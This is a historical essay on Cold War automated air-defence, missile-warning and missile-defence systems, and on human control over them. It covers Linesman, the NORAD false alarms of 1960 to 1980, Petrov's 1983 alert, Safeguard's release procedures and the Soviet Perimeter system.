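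The computers took far longer than the radars. In January 1971 the new radars were operational but work on the computers was continuing, according to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament. A year later the defence minister Lord Lambton expected the West Drayton computers to enter service late in 1973 (Hansard, 1972). The cost had reached £94 million by the end of March 1972. Hansard also records that when Lambton gave this figure in the Commons, the MP Leslie Huckfield asked whether the job that Linesman was meant to do "can be done at all".

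Linesman became fully operational in March 1974, but by then its military assumptions were out of date. Air attack on Britain was again possible, so the defence might have to keep working under fire. The RAF used West Drayton's interception-control equipment only for training. For real interceptions it relied on standby computers at two of the radar stations, Neatishead in Norfolk and Boulmer in Northumberland. West Drayton combined the radar reports into a national picture and sent it out, while controllers at the stations directed the fighters.

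This arrangement kept the main benefit of the central site, a single picture that covered more than 1,000 nautical miles in each direction and included civilian radar data. If West Drayton had been destroyed, the two stations would have lost that wider picture but could still have guided fighters with their own radars. Even in peacetime, the quality of the picture depended on the links that fed it. Three radar stations in Scotland had no data link to West Drayton, so their crews read out aircraft positions for operators there to enter by hand.

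The RAF put the money set aside for improving Linesman into a replacement, the Improved United Kingdom Air Defence Ground Environment. This system was in service in the 1990s and spread the work across a network of sites. A dozen long-range radars, radar aircraft and Royal Navy ships exchanged data and voice messages over protected communications, so the defence no longer depended on one building.

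### A shared picture without a centre

Warships started differently. During the Second World War, the US Navy divided the sky around a group of ships into wedges and gave one to each ship. Each ship tracked the aircraft in its wedge, directed the guns and fighters there, and reported each aircraft's position to the other ships by voice radio. Sailors on every ship plotted these reports by hand, so every ship had its own copy of the whole picture, and the next ship could pick up an aircraft that crossed into its wedge.

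The weak point of central control was the speed of the people doing the plotting. *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a first-hand account by Boslaugh, a retired captain who worked in the Navy's project office, describes a massed kamikaze attack that almost overwhelmed the plotters. John Connally, a wartime fighter director who later became Secretary of the Navy, had to stop directing the whole force's fighters to guide one pair himself. The force lost its central direction even though the ship had not been hit. Jets later doubled the speed of the attackers. Exercises in the early 1950s showed that the fleet could not cope with a massed attack by jets and fast missiles, and the Navy kept the result Top Secret.

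The Navy's answer was the Naval Tactical Data System, which two naval engineers conceived in 1955. The Navy had already tried analogue computers, but they had too many moving parts or vacuum tubes to be reliable. The new system used transistorised digital computers, a technology the engineers borrowed from the Navy's codebreakers. Each ship with the system had its own computers, and a radio data link between ships replaced the spoken reports. Another link carried instructions to the fighters.

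If one ship had been sunk, the force would have lost that ship's radar and weapons, but the others would still have had computers and a copy of the tracks. If jamming had cut the data link, each ship could have kept fighting using its own radar. The force would then have lost much of the benefit of sharing tracks, including warning of aircraft that only another ship could detect. Two ships might also have fired at the same target while a second attacker got through.

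Sharing information left open the question of who would control the weapons. In 1962 some of the officers due to command the Navy's new missile frigates went to the project office to object after learning that their ships would have the system. They said that no computer was going to tell them what to do or fire their nuclear-tipped missiles, and that they would go to sea with the system switched off. The engineers answered that it would aid the captain's judgment and would "never, on its own, fire their weapons".

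The captains had some reason to worry about the system's advice as well as about firing, because one of its programs evaluated threats and assigned weapons to them. A captain could keep the final decision and still come to depend on the computer's choice of target, particularly when hundreds of aircraft were approaching and there was no time to check its work by hand.

The engineers' promise also left the captains less freedom than they wanted. Boslaugh recalls that the project office did not mention that an officer who refused to use the system would probably be removed from command immediately and perhaps court-martialled. Connally and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wanted the system in the fleet within five years instead of the usual thirteen. The captains kept the authority to fire, but the Navy had already decided that they would use the computer in combat.

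## What happened when warning computers reported false attacks?

The naval captains who distrusted their new computer could check it against their own ship's radar, but the officers who watched for nuclear missiles worked hundreds or thousands of miles from the sensors and saw only figures that computers had already processed. Several times between 1960 and 1983, those figures indicated an attack when there was none.

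### From the sensors to the President

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the order in which sensors would detect an attack. Infrared satellites would report a launch first. Coastal radars called Pave Paws would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect ICBMs several minutes after that.

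The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts. Duty officers at those three posts could therefore compare NORAD's data on submarine-launched missiles with data received directly from the sensors. For ICBMs reported by the northern radars, they had only NORAD's data.

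If anything looked suspicious, the duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. These calls were frequent because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also picked up other sources of heat. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine calls and 78 about possible threats to North America. For a more serious threat they held a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. NORAD's commander had to state how confident he was that an attack was under way. If he said "medium" or "high", the call became a Missile Attack Conference and the President joined it. As of October 1980, nobody had convened a Missile Attack Conference.

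Only the President could order a launch, but Strategic Air Command could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines without waiting for a conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained why to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). Some armed bombers were always in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, so crews had to react to any warning, however unlikely it seemed.

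Carter had already asked about false warnings after visiting the Pentagon's command centre. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, his national security adviser, Brzezinski (1978), reported seven false warnings since 1960. NORAD's stated confidence in an attack had been "no" in every case.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, soon after the Thule radar in Greenland began operating, it reported dozens of missiles heading for North America. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its highest alert level before officials realised that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway.

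The echoes were real, but the computer calculated the wrong distance from them. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the moon and back, compared with about three hundredths of a second for a missile 3,000 miles away. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, its computer can match the moon's late echo to a recent pulse and place the object far too close.

The United States did not yet have its network of warning satellites, so NORAD could not check the radar against a second kind of sensor. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, took that as a reason to doubt the report. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that officers quickly understood the warning was false. Engineers then changed the system to reject echoes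 from the moon.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was testing its new 427M computers on the same equipment it used for live warning. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack from the tests appeared on the live screens, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to records published by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

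Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, relayed Brown's account of the incident to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon had noticed that the warning did not agree with the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both systems were working. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the data was live for three minutes and that NORAD made its formal assessment eight minutes after the data first appeared.

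Ten fighters took off in those few minutes, as did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, though neither the President nor the Defense Secretary was aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increase in their readiness. Brown had an interest in calming the President, but his report was secret, detailed and written less than two weeks after the false alarm, so it is probably the better evidence.

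Nobody has fully explained the cause of the false alarm. UPI (2019) repeats the popular version, in which an officer loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says that output from test software somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both were at fault.

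NORAD could still prevent a repetition by keeping tests away from the live system. The Pentagon banned anyone from connecting the test computer without warning everyone concerned, and NORAD built a separate test centre. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, put the centre's cost at $16 million.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false warning was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

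### The faulty circuit of June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by sending them a continuous message. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty circuit in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's first memorandum to Carter about the incident, and the Senate report give this sequence:

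| Time after the first false display | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command | The screen showed 2 submarine missiles |
| 18 seconds | Strategic Air Command | The number rose, quickly reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command | The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 minutes | Strategic Air Command | The screen showed 2,020 ICBMs |
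| 12 minutes | Pentagon | The screen showed 200 submarine missiles |
| Soon afterwards | Probably the Pentagon | The screen showed 220 ICBMs, all marked as having already landed |
| 32 minutes | All command posts | The Threat Assessment Conference ended |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command | The alert ended |

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the numbers were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts had different numbers. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles. But because of that separate route, NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

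Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. According to the senators, this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. It also set off the conference's standard precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, though the senators say this happened after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

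A well-known series of telephone calls probably also took place that night. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, recalled Brzezinski telling him that Odom had woken Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the President when Odom rang a third time to say that other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979, but Kimball puts them on 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and Odom wrote that day that he had listened in on the conference during the night.

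The circuit had shown signs of trouble once before, on 28 May, when the screen in Nebraska showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the one in Maryland showed 9,000. After 3 June NORAD installed a program to catch the error, then ran the computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The error recurred on 6 June, and the program failed to stop it. The Nebraska screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Maryland screen 2,020 and the Pentagon screen six. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

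Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, but that did not fully explain the false reports. Stray twos account for a count of 2,020 missiles but not for 9,000 or six, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests. The message design was a more serious fault than the chip, because any component that corrupted the line check could create a plausible report of an attack, and nothing compared the outgoing message with the data behind it.

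NORAD therefore changed the line check to an ordinary communications message with no missile numbers. It added a program to trace each warning through the equipment and a screen that showed what the other posts were receiving. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to move forces or raise their readiness in response to a computer-generated warning unless a sensor confirmed it.

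These changes dealt with the known faults, but new ones appeared. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring and that the command posts' computers still did not process data identically. Two posts could therefore show different results even when neither had a broken part, which made disagreements between them harder to interpret.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

In 1972 the Soviet Union planned a combined network of warning radars and satellites. The first satellites, called Oko, were unreliable. Only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way. The military nevertheless put the system on full duty in 1982.

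An Oko satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the visible edge of the Earth. Its sensors could detect a missile's hot exhaust against the blackness of space, but not against the Earth's surface. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. According to Podvig, the software could not handle such reflections properly.

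Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellite control centre south of Moscow. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes a siren and a panel with the word "LAUNCH" in red letters. The computer rated the detection of a single missile as highly reliable. More reports followed, the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and the screens eventually showed five missiles.

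Petrov called his commanders and reported a false alarm. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and neither the telescopes nor the ground radars confirmed the launches. The radars could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, well into their flight. A lack of radar contacts in the first few minutes would therefore have been normal in a real attack too, so Petrov had to base his decision mainly on the small number of missiles and the lack of a telescope sighting.

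That reasoning depended on an assumption about American plans. It would have been less reliable if the Soviet Union had feared a small first strike against its leaders, as some Soviet officials did. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, point out that the United States was then preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. These could have reached Soviet targets much faster than missiles from Montana.

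Investigators traced the warning to Cosmos 1382, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections better, according to Russia Matters. In 1991 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite of a new type that could reportedly detect missiles against the background of the Earth.

Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on the information in the false alert, although popular accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Petrov was several levels below the people who could order an attack, and his centre's computers sent the alert up to them automatically. The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. In Podvig's account, the decision to fire would have come after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union was building Perimeter to make retaliation possible even then.

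If Podvig is right, Petrov's report spared his superiors several minutes of acute alarm when relations with the United States were bad, but it was not the last safeguard against war. Petrov could not have known how his superiors would react, and it still took courage to report a fault in a system they were proud of.

### The KGB's model of the balance of power

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, also used a computer to judge the risk of an attack before any missile was launched. In 1981 it began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing one.

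A secret American review, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in 1990, describes the computer model the KGB used alongside the programme. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items covering military, economic and political strength, and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered a score of 60 enough for safety. Below 40, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior and its leaders could no longer count on deterring a surprise attack. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

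This number measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. If the American economy grew while the Soviet one stood still, the score would fall even if nobody in Washington had become more willing to start a war. The threshold was based on the assumption that the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead, so Soviet weakness counted as evidence of American intentions.

The reports from abroad had a similar flaw. Moscow gave its officers lists of possible signs of an attack, such as blood drives and lights in government offices at night. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that colleagues who did not believe in an attack reported such signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters then treated the reports as support for its fears. The lights in a ministry might be on for the cleaners, but officers would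 have earned no credit for saying so. More reports made the case look stronger without providing an independent check, since they all came from the same instructions.

A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent conflict, but some historians who have used records declassified later argue that they genuinely feared one.

### Did the human checks work, or were people lucky?

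Hart and Goldwater firmly denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but the "human part correctly evaluated it". Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data. An opinion article in Warrior Maven calls later talk of a near miss greatly exaggerated, and points out that no false warning had ever led to a Missile Attack Conference.

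The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thought the same errors could have had worse results during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. He also criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the faults lay in the design of the whole system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* warns that errors may eventually combine in a way that convinces the people in charge that an attack is real.

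The coincidence Sagan described was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, Soviet crews launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training. The early path of one was consistent with an impact in the United States, and officers called a Threat Assessment Conference. If the faulty circuit had malfunctioned that day instead of eleven weeks later, the screens would have shown a mass attack while the sensors were detecting real missiles. Officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the warning, though they could still have noticed that the sensors had detected four missiles, not hundreds.

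The checks worked in 1979 and 1980 because the errors arose after the sensors had collected their data, and officers could look at the correct readings directly. In 1960 and 1983 the sensors themselves supplied the misleading signals, so people had to look for other evidence. Both times they relied partly on judgments about how the enemy would behave.

Submarine missiles left little time for such judgments. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook part of a rocket falling from orbit for a missile launched off the coast. The Pentagon called Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

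The record is also worse for smaller decisions than for the decision to launch. On 6 June 1980, Strategic Air Command sent crews to their bombers for a second time. The same fault had occurred three days earlier, and NORAD was still trying to reproduce it. The crews followed a procedure that required them to act first. Such steps were reversible, and without them a real attack might have caught the bombers on the ground. However, Soviet officers might have detected the activity and taken precautions in response. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

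Brown worried that repeated false warnings would lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if an enemy had first fed false data into the system. A rule that makes people slower to believe the computer reduces the risk that they will act on a false warning, but increases the risk that they will ignore a real one.

### Launch on warning and human control

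False warnings matter most under a policy of launch on warning. The former missile officer Bruce Blair argued that American safeguards weakened when launch on warning entered the war plans in the late 1970s. Until then, the need for proof that an attack was under way or had already occurred had been a stronger barrier to retaliation.

In 1984 Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, arguing that launch on warning left so little time that computers would in effect make the decision. He claimed this was unconstitutional because it took the decision to go to war away from Congress and the President. The federal courts dismissed the suit without ruling on whether launch on warning was lawful, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1988.

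The events of 3 June 1980 partly support both sides of that case. Officers doubted the warning within two or three minutes, so they were not simply obeying the computer. But the formal conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real ICBM could have landed. A President who wanted to launch before impact would have had to act before it ended.

The United States has since put human control into written policy. The Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the country would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress said that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out such a decision.

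The word "informing" in the 2022 policy covers the stage at which the 1979 and 1980 failures occurred. People fully controlled the weapons on those days, but computers had already selected and combined the data on their main screens. A person who must approve a shot can still approve it based on a mistaken view of the situation, as the crew of an American cruiser did in 1988 when they shot down the airliner Iran Air 655.

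## Could the first missile defences wait for a human decision?

In June 1980 officers needed about two minutes to start doubting a false report of missiles. A defence against real missiles might have had less time to track a warhead, launch an interceptor and destroy the warhead. Time's *The ABM* puts the speed of a warhead entering the atmosphere at about 18,000 miles per hour, or five miles a second. At that speed, a warhead 300 miles from its target would reach it in one minute.

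In 1955 the US Army asked Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, to study missile defence. Within seven months, the engineers concluded that the system would have to be "automatic with only the power of veto exercised by man", according to *History of ABM Development*, the first part of Bell Laboratories' (1975) history of its twenty years of work on anti-ballistic missiles (ABM). The system might have to engage 20 targets a minute, or one every three seconds. Shooting down 10 to 15 percent of attackers had been acceptable for air defences in the Second World War, but the engineers wanted to stop 95 to 100 percent of nuclear warheads.

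Designers of the first missile defences considered intercepting missiles halfway through their flight, which would have left more time. But the interceptor would have had to be as formidable as its target, and the defence would have needed data from close to the launch point, so they chose to intercept near the end of the flight. This also helped with decoys, because air slows a light balloon much more than a heavy warhead. However, waiting for the atmosphere to separate them left less time to shoot.

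The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so using them required the President's authority. The designers had to fit a presidential decision into a process that moved too fast for an officer to approve each shot.

### An engagement in North Dakota

The United States built one such defence, Safeguard. President Nixon announced it in 1969 to protect the silos of Minuteman ICBMs, replacing Sentinel, a plan that had included defences for cities. Safeguard was to have up to 12 sites, but the 1972 arms treaty with the Soviet Union and further cuts by Congress reduced that to one, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, with 100 interceptors.

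The perimeter acquisition radar would have detected an attack first. *Safeguard System*, a chapter of the Bell Laboratories history, describes it as a concrete building with 6,888 antenna elements on one face. A computer steered the beam electronically, so the radar could switch from one object to another without turning. The computer calculated each object's path and sent the results to the missile direction centre. According to another chapter, *Safeguard System Evaluation*, the computer's programs also ranked the objects by their estimated probability of being warheads.

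The missile direction centre had a second radar, the missile site radar, whose four faces covered the whole sky. This radar tracked incoming warheads at closer range and guided the interceptors. There were two types:

- Spartan, a long-range missile, exploded above the atmosphere. Its X-rays could wreck a warhead's circuits from several miles away.
- Sprint, a much faster missile with a smaller nuclear charge, attacked warheads that had got past Spartan and entered the atmosphere.

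A Spartan's nuclear burst could block the defence's own radar or destroy another interceptor, so the programs had to plan the explosions together. They also had to keep the explosions away from the corridors through which Minuteman missiles would climb if the President launched them.

A Spartan missile left its underground cell on the first of its three rocket stages. The computer on the ground ignited the third stage above the atmosphere, steered the missile towards the target and detonated it. A Sprint missile left its cell before the radar had begun to track it. The computer predicted the missile's path, pointed the radar to where it should appear, and sent final steering orders while the missile's second stage burned. Throughout the battle, the computer had to process radar echoes and send the radar new commands every few milliseconds.

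### The release and the stop controls

The Safeguard commander worked from the Ballistic Missile Defense Center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, beside the combat centre of the continental air-defence command. *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, the history's chapter on the centre, describes the release procedure. After the President gave authority, staff in the combat centre entered a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority. This authorised the use of Safeguard's whole stockpile, and the computers could then choose individual targets and fire.

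This release was the only manual step the engagement had to wait for. *Safeguard System* describes the person as "a controller rather than an operator". Safeguard had a human in the loop to release the whole system, and human override after that.

On paper, the commander had extensive powers to override the system. The commander's console had controls to hold the Spartans' fire and to block nuclear enabling. For an individual target, the commander could order the system to hold fire, break off an engagement or force an interception. Some orders from Colorado took effect automatically in North Dakota, while others required an officer at the site to act on them.

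Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach* complains that the military user insisted on controls such as Hold Fire, Force Intercept and Command Destruct (which would destroy an interceptor in flight). These had been useful against aircraft, but the designers judged them ineffective for missile defence. To stop a particular Sprint interceptor, an officer would have had to find the right target on a crowded screen, judge that the computer was wrong and enter the command within seconds. Stopping every launch was more practical, but it would have let real warheads through along with any false targets.

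The designers also gave the commander's centre in Colorado the smallest computer. It had one processor and no backup, while the missile direction centre had ten processors, seven for running the battle and three for exercises and spares. The designers argued that the Colorado centre controlled no radars or missiles in flight, so a failure there would not materially weaken the defence. That was reasonable if the aim was to keep the interceptors firing. But a failure after release could have cut the commander off from the controls for stopping the interceptors while the computers in North Dakota kept running the battle.

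Government agencies responsible for nuclear safety began their intensive final reviews of the release equipment after Bell Laboratories had sent the designs for manufacture. A year later, the agencies required a new way of enabling launches. The engineers resented the cost and delay, and wished the agencies had written down their requirements before design work began.

### Software that could not be tested in a war

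Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg (1975), in *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*, count 735,000 instructions in the real-time programs, including those for exercises. The support programs had another 580,000 statements, and the installation and maintenance programs had 830,000 instructions. Test programs and specialised simulations brought the total to nearly 2.5 million. Development took 90 months from the first Sentinel requirements to the finished system. A subcontract covered much of the work, employed up to about 800 people and had cost over $130 million by October 1974.

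Much of the testing took place at Meck Island in the Pacific, where Safeguard's developers fired interceptors at real missiles. They conducted 70 missions, of which 12 failed. The targets caused four of the failures, the Sprint and Spartan interceptors caused three each, and computer hardware and an error in classifying a target caused one each. The developers succeeded on a second attempt after seven of the eight failures caused by Safeguard itself.

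This was a good record for interceptions of one or a few targets, but the tests on Meck could not reproduce a mass attack. The island had no perimeter radar, and the tests included neither heavy traffic nor nuclear explosions. The software there left out the battle-planning functions because they were not needed without those conditions.

The developers relied on simulated attacks to test these functions, at a test centre in New Jersey and later in North Dakota. They divided the computer into two parts. One generated false radar echoes, which special equipment fed into the radar receiver. The other ran the real battle programs, which responded as if an attack were under way. The developers could check whether the programs handled the expected number of targets, but the results depended on how well the developers had predicted Soviet warheads, decoys and the effects of nuclear bursts.

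The tests gave even less evidence about human control. For the Meck missions, engineers wrote software that carried out planned sequences of console operations, so operators had fewer actions to perform during the test. This made results easier to repeat, but it also meant that they depended much less on whether an officer could understand the screen and intervene in time.

Bell Laboratories cited the finished system's reliable 24-hour operation as a convincing answer to critics who had called the software too complex. This was strong evidence that the engineers could build a working system, but it did not show how the software would perform in its first nuclear battle. That objection came up again in the dispute over SDI's software.

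Safeguard began operating shortly after 1 April 1975. In October, just after it reached full strength, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976. The decision reflected Safeguard's limited value against the growing number of Soviet warheads, which could outnumber its 100 interceptors many times over.

### The defence of Moscow

On 4 March 1961 the Soviet Union's experimental System A, in Kazakhstan, destroyed the warhead of a medium-range R-12 missile with a non-nuclear interceptor. Radars at three sites measured the distance to the target, and a central computer combined the measurements to find its position and guide the interceptor. In 1962 an American Nike-Zeus fired from the Pacific intercepted a Titan ICBM launched from California.

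Grigory Kisunko, System A's chief designer, later led the design of A-35, the first missile defence of Moscow. It entered service in stages during the 1970s with 64 launchers for nuclear-armed interceptors. Large radars sent their data to a main command and computing centre outside the city, which assigned targets to the firing sites. Control was more centralised than in System A's small experiment because the centre had to divide incoming targets among several groups of launchers.

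Its successor, A-135, went on duty in 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It used a four-sided radar north of Moscow, Elbrus-2 computers and two types of interceptor, one for use above the atmosphere and a faster one for use within it, much like Spartan and Sprint.

According to Russian descriptions, the Moscow defences had an automatic mode in which computers could select targets and launch and guide interceptors without further action by the crew. In some of these accounts, the A-135 radar could also continue the battle by itself if it lost contact with the command post. The radars and launchers are well documented, partly because American satellites could photograph them and the 1972 treaty limited them, but there is much less public evidence for automatic firing. It is technically plausible, since A-135's short-range interceptors had as little time to work with as Sprint.

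"Automatic" might mean that the computers ran the engagement after a senior officer had unlocked the nuclear weapons, or that they could begin one without that permission. The first arrangement would resemble Safeguard. There is no firm public evidence for the second. A successful automatic interception on a test range would not prove it, because a test does not show who had authority to release the weapons in war.

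### What people could still decide

The common solution was to enable the defence before the warheads arrived and let the computer run the engagement. If early warning came 15 minutes before impact, a President might have had several minutes to decide, but an officer asked to approve each Sprint interceptor would have had almost no time.

This made the human decision depend on the warning network, which produced several false alarms. Enabling a defence on a false warning was less dangerous than launching ICBMs on one, because the interceptors still needed a target. If Safeguard had been operating and enabled during the computer fault of June 1980, its radars should have found no missiles, and the commander could have withdrawn the permission.

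Safeguard could launch and guide a Spartan using target data from the perimeter radar alone, without waiting for the missile site radar to detect the same object. In an enabled system, a radar error like the one at Thule in 1960 might therefore have led to nuclear explosions high over North America with no attack under way.

The harm from waiting for better evidence depended on what the system was defending. Safeguard had to save only enough Minuteman missiles for retaliation, and Bell Laboratories acknowledged that a wide range of reliability would have been acceptable for that purpose. A late release that lost a few silos might have been tolerable, unless the first warheads destroyed the radars. A defence of cities would have allowed much less delay.

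Engineers had also made some of the most important decisions years earlier, when they wrote the rules for telling warheads from debris. From 1967 to 1972 they repeatedly asked for radar measurements of Soviet missile tests, but never received any in the missile site radar's frequency band, so they relied partly on American test missiles and simulations. If Soviet warheads had looked different from these on radar, an officer with a stop button would have had little chance of noticing the mistake during the battle.

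Finally, the release procedure depended on somebody obtaining the President's authority in time. The same problem had already arisen with bombers. In the mid-1950s, according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower approved advance instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. He later supported broader instructions for commanders who could not reach the President during an attack. Congress later required a human decision in the law on SDI, but such a requirement does not settle how early the decision may be made. A President could have approved the use of interceptors years before an attack, without knowing what warning would trigger their launch.

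## Was the Soviet Dead Hand automatic?

Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand, also relied on permission given in advance, but for retaliation after the leaders' death. Some former Soviet officials said it could fire without anyone's decision, while others said officers in a bunker had to choose to launch.

The need for such a system followed from Soviet strategy. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), a high-level commission recommended in the late 1960s that the country ride out a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. In one Soviet document, the military expected to lose about 85 percent of its mobile missile launchers and still be able to hit 80 American targets with the rest.

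The surviving missiles would have been useless without an order, and very few people could give one. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. The leader would probably have held a conference call with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central command. A single attack on Moscow might have killed all three.

Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* dates the approval of Perimeter's development to 1974. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet fear of a decapitating strike on the leadership grew later in the decade, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a defence industry adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, believed that the Pershings could reach Moscow but not most Soviet missiles. In a 1992 conversation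 recorded in Mishulovich's *Interview with Colonel General*, he concluded that their only possible target was the leadership.

The project ran into trouble, and West Hawaii Today (2012) credits Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist, with making it work. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket in flight triggered the launch of an ICBM far away. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

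### From the leaders' permission to the launch

In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order until the leaders issued the preliminary command. The same command could authorise a reserve command post to retaliate if the leaders were no longer able to.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, sets out the conditions the reserve post had to meet. Hoffman's description, which Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* quotes, adds the duty officers, who would have sat in a concrete globe deep underground. Together the two accounts give this procedure:

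| Step | Question or action | Who or what carries it out | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have the leaders given permission in advance? | People: the top leadership | The post cannot launch |
| 2 | Have nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory? | Sensors | The post waits |
| 3 | Has the post lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff? | Communications equipment | The leaders keep the decision |
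| 4 | Should the command rockets go? | People: the duty crew | The post does not retaliate |
| 5 | The rockets broadcast the launch order and codes | Machine | |
| 6 | The surviving silo missiles launch | Machine | |

If a false alarm like the one Petrov reported in 1983 had led the leaders to give permission, the procedure would have stopped at step 2 because no warheads would have landed. If a real attack had destroyed Moscow, the sensors would have registered the explosions, the lines would have gone dead, and the crew would have had to decide.

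A command rocket carried radio equipment instead of a warhead. It would have flown over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, transmitting continuously. Its signal could launch a silo missile without action by the missile's crew, who might have been dead or cut off. Later versions could also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

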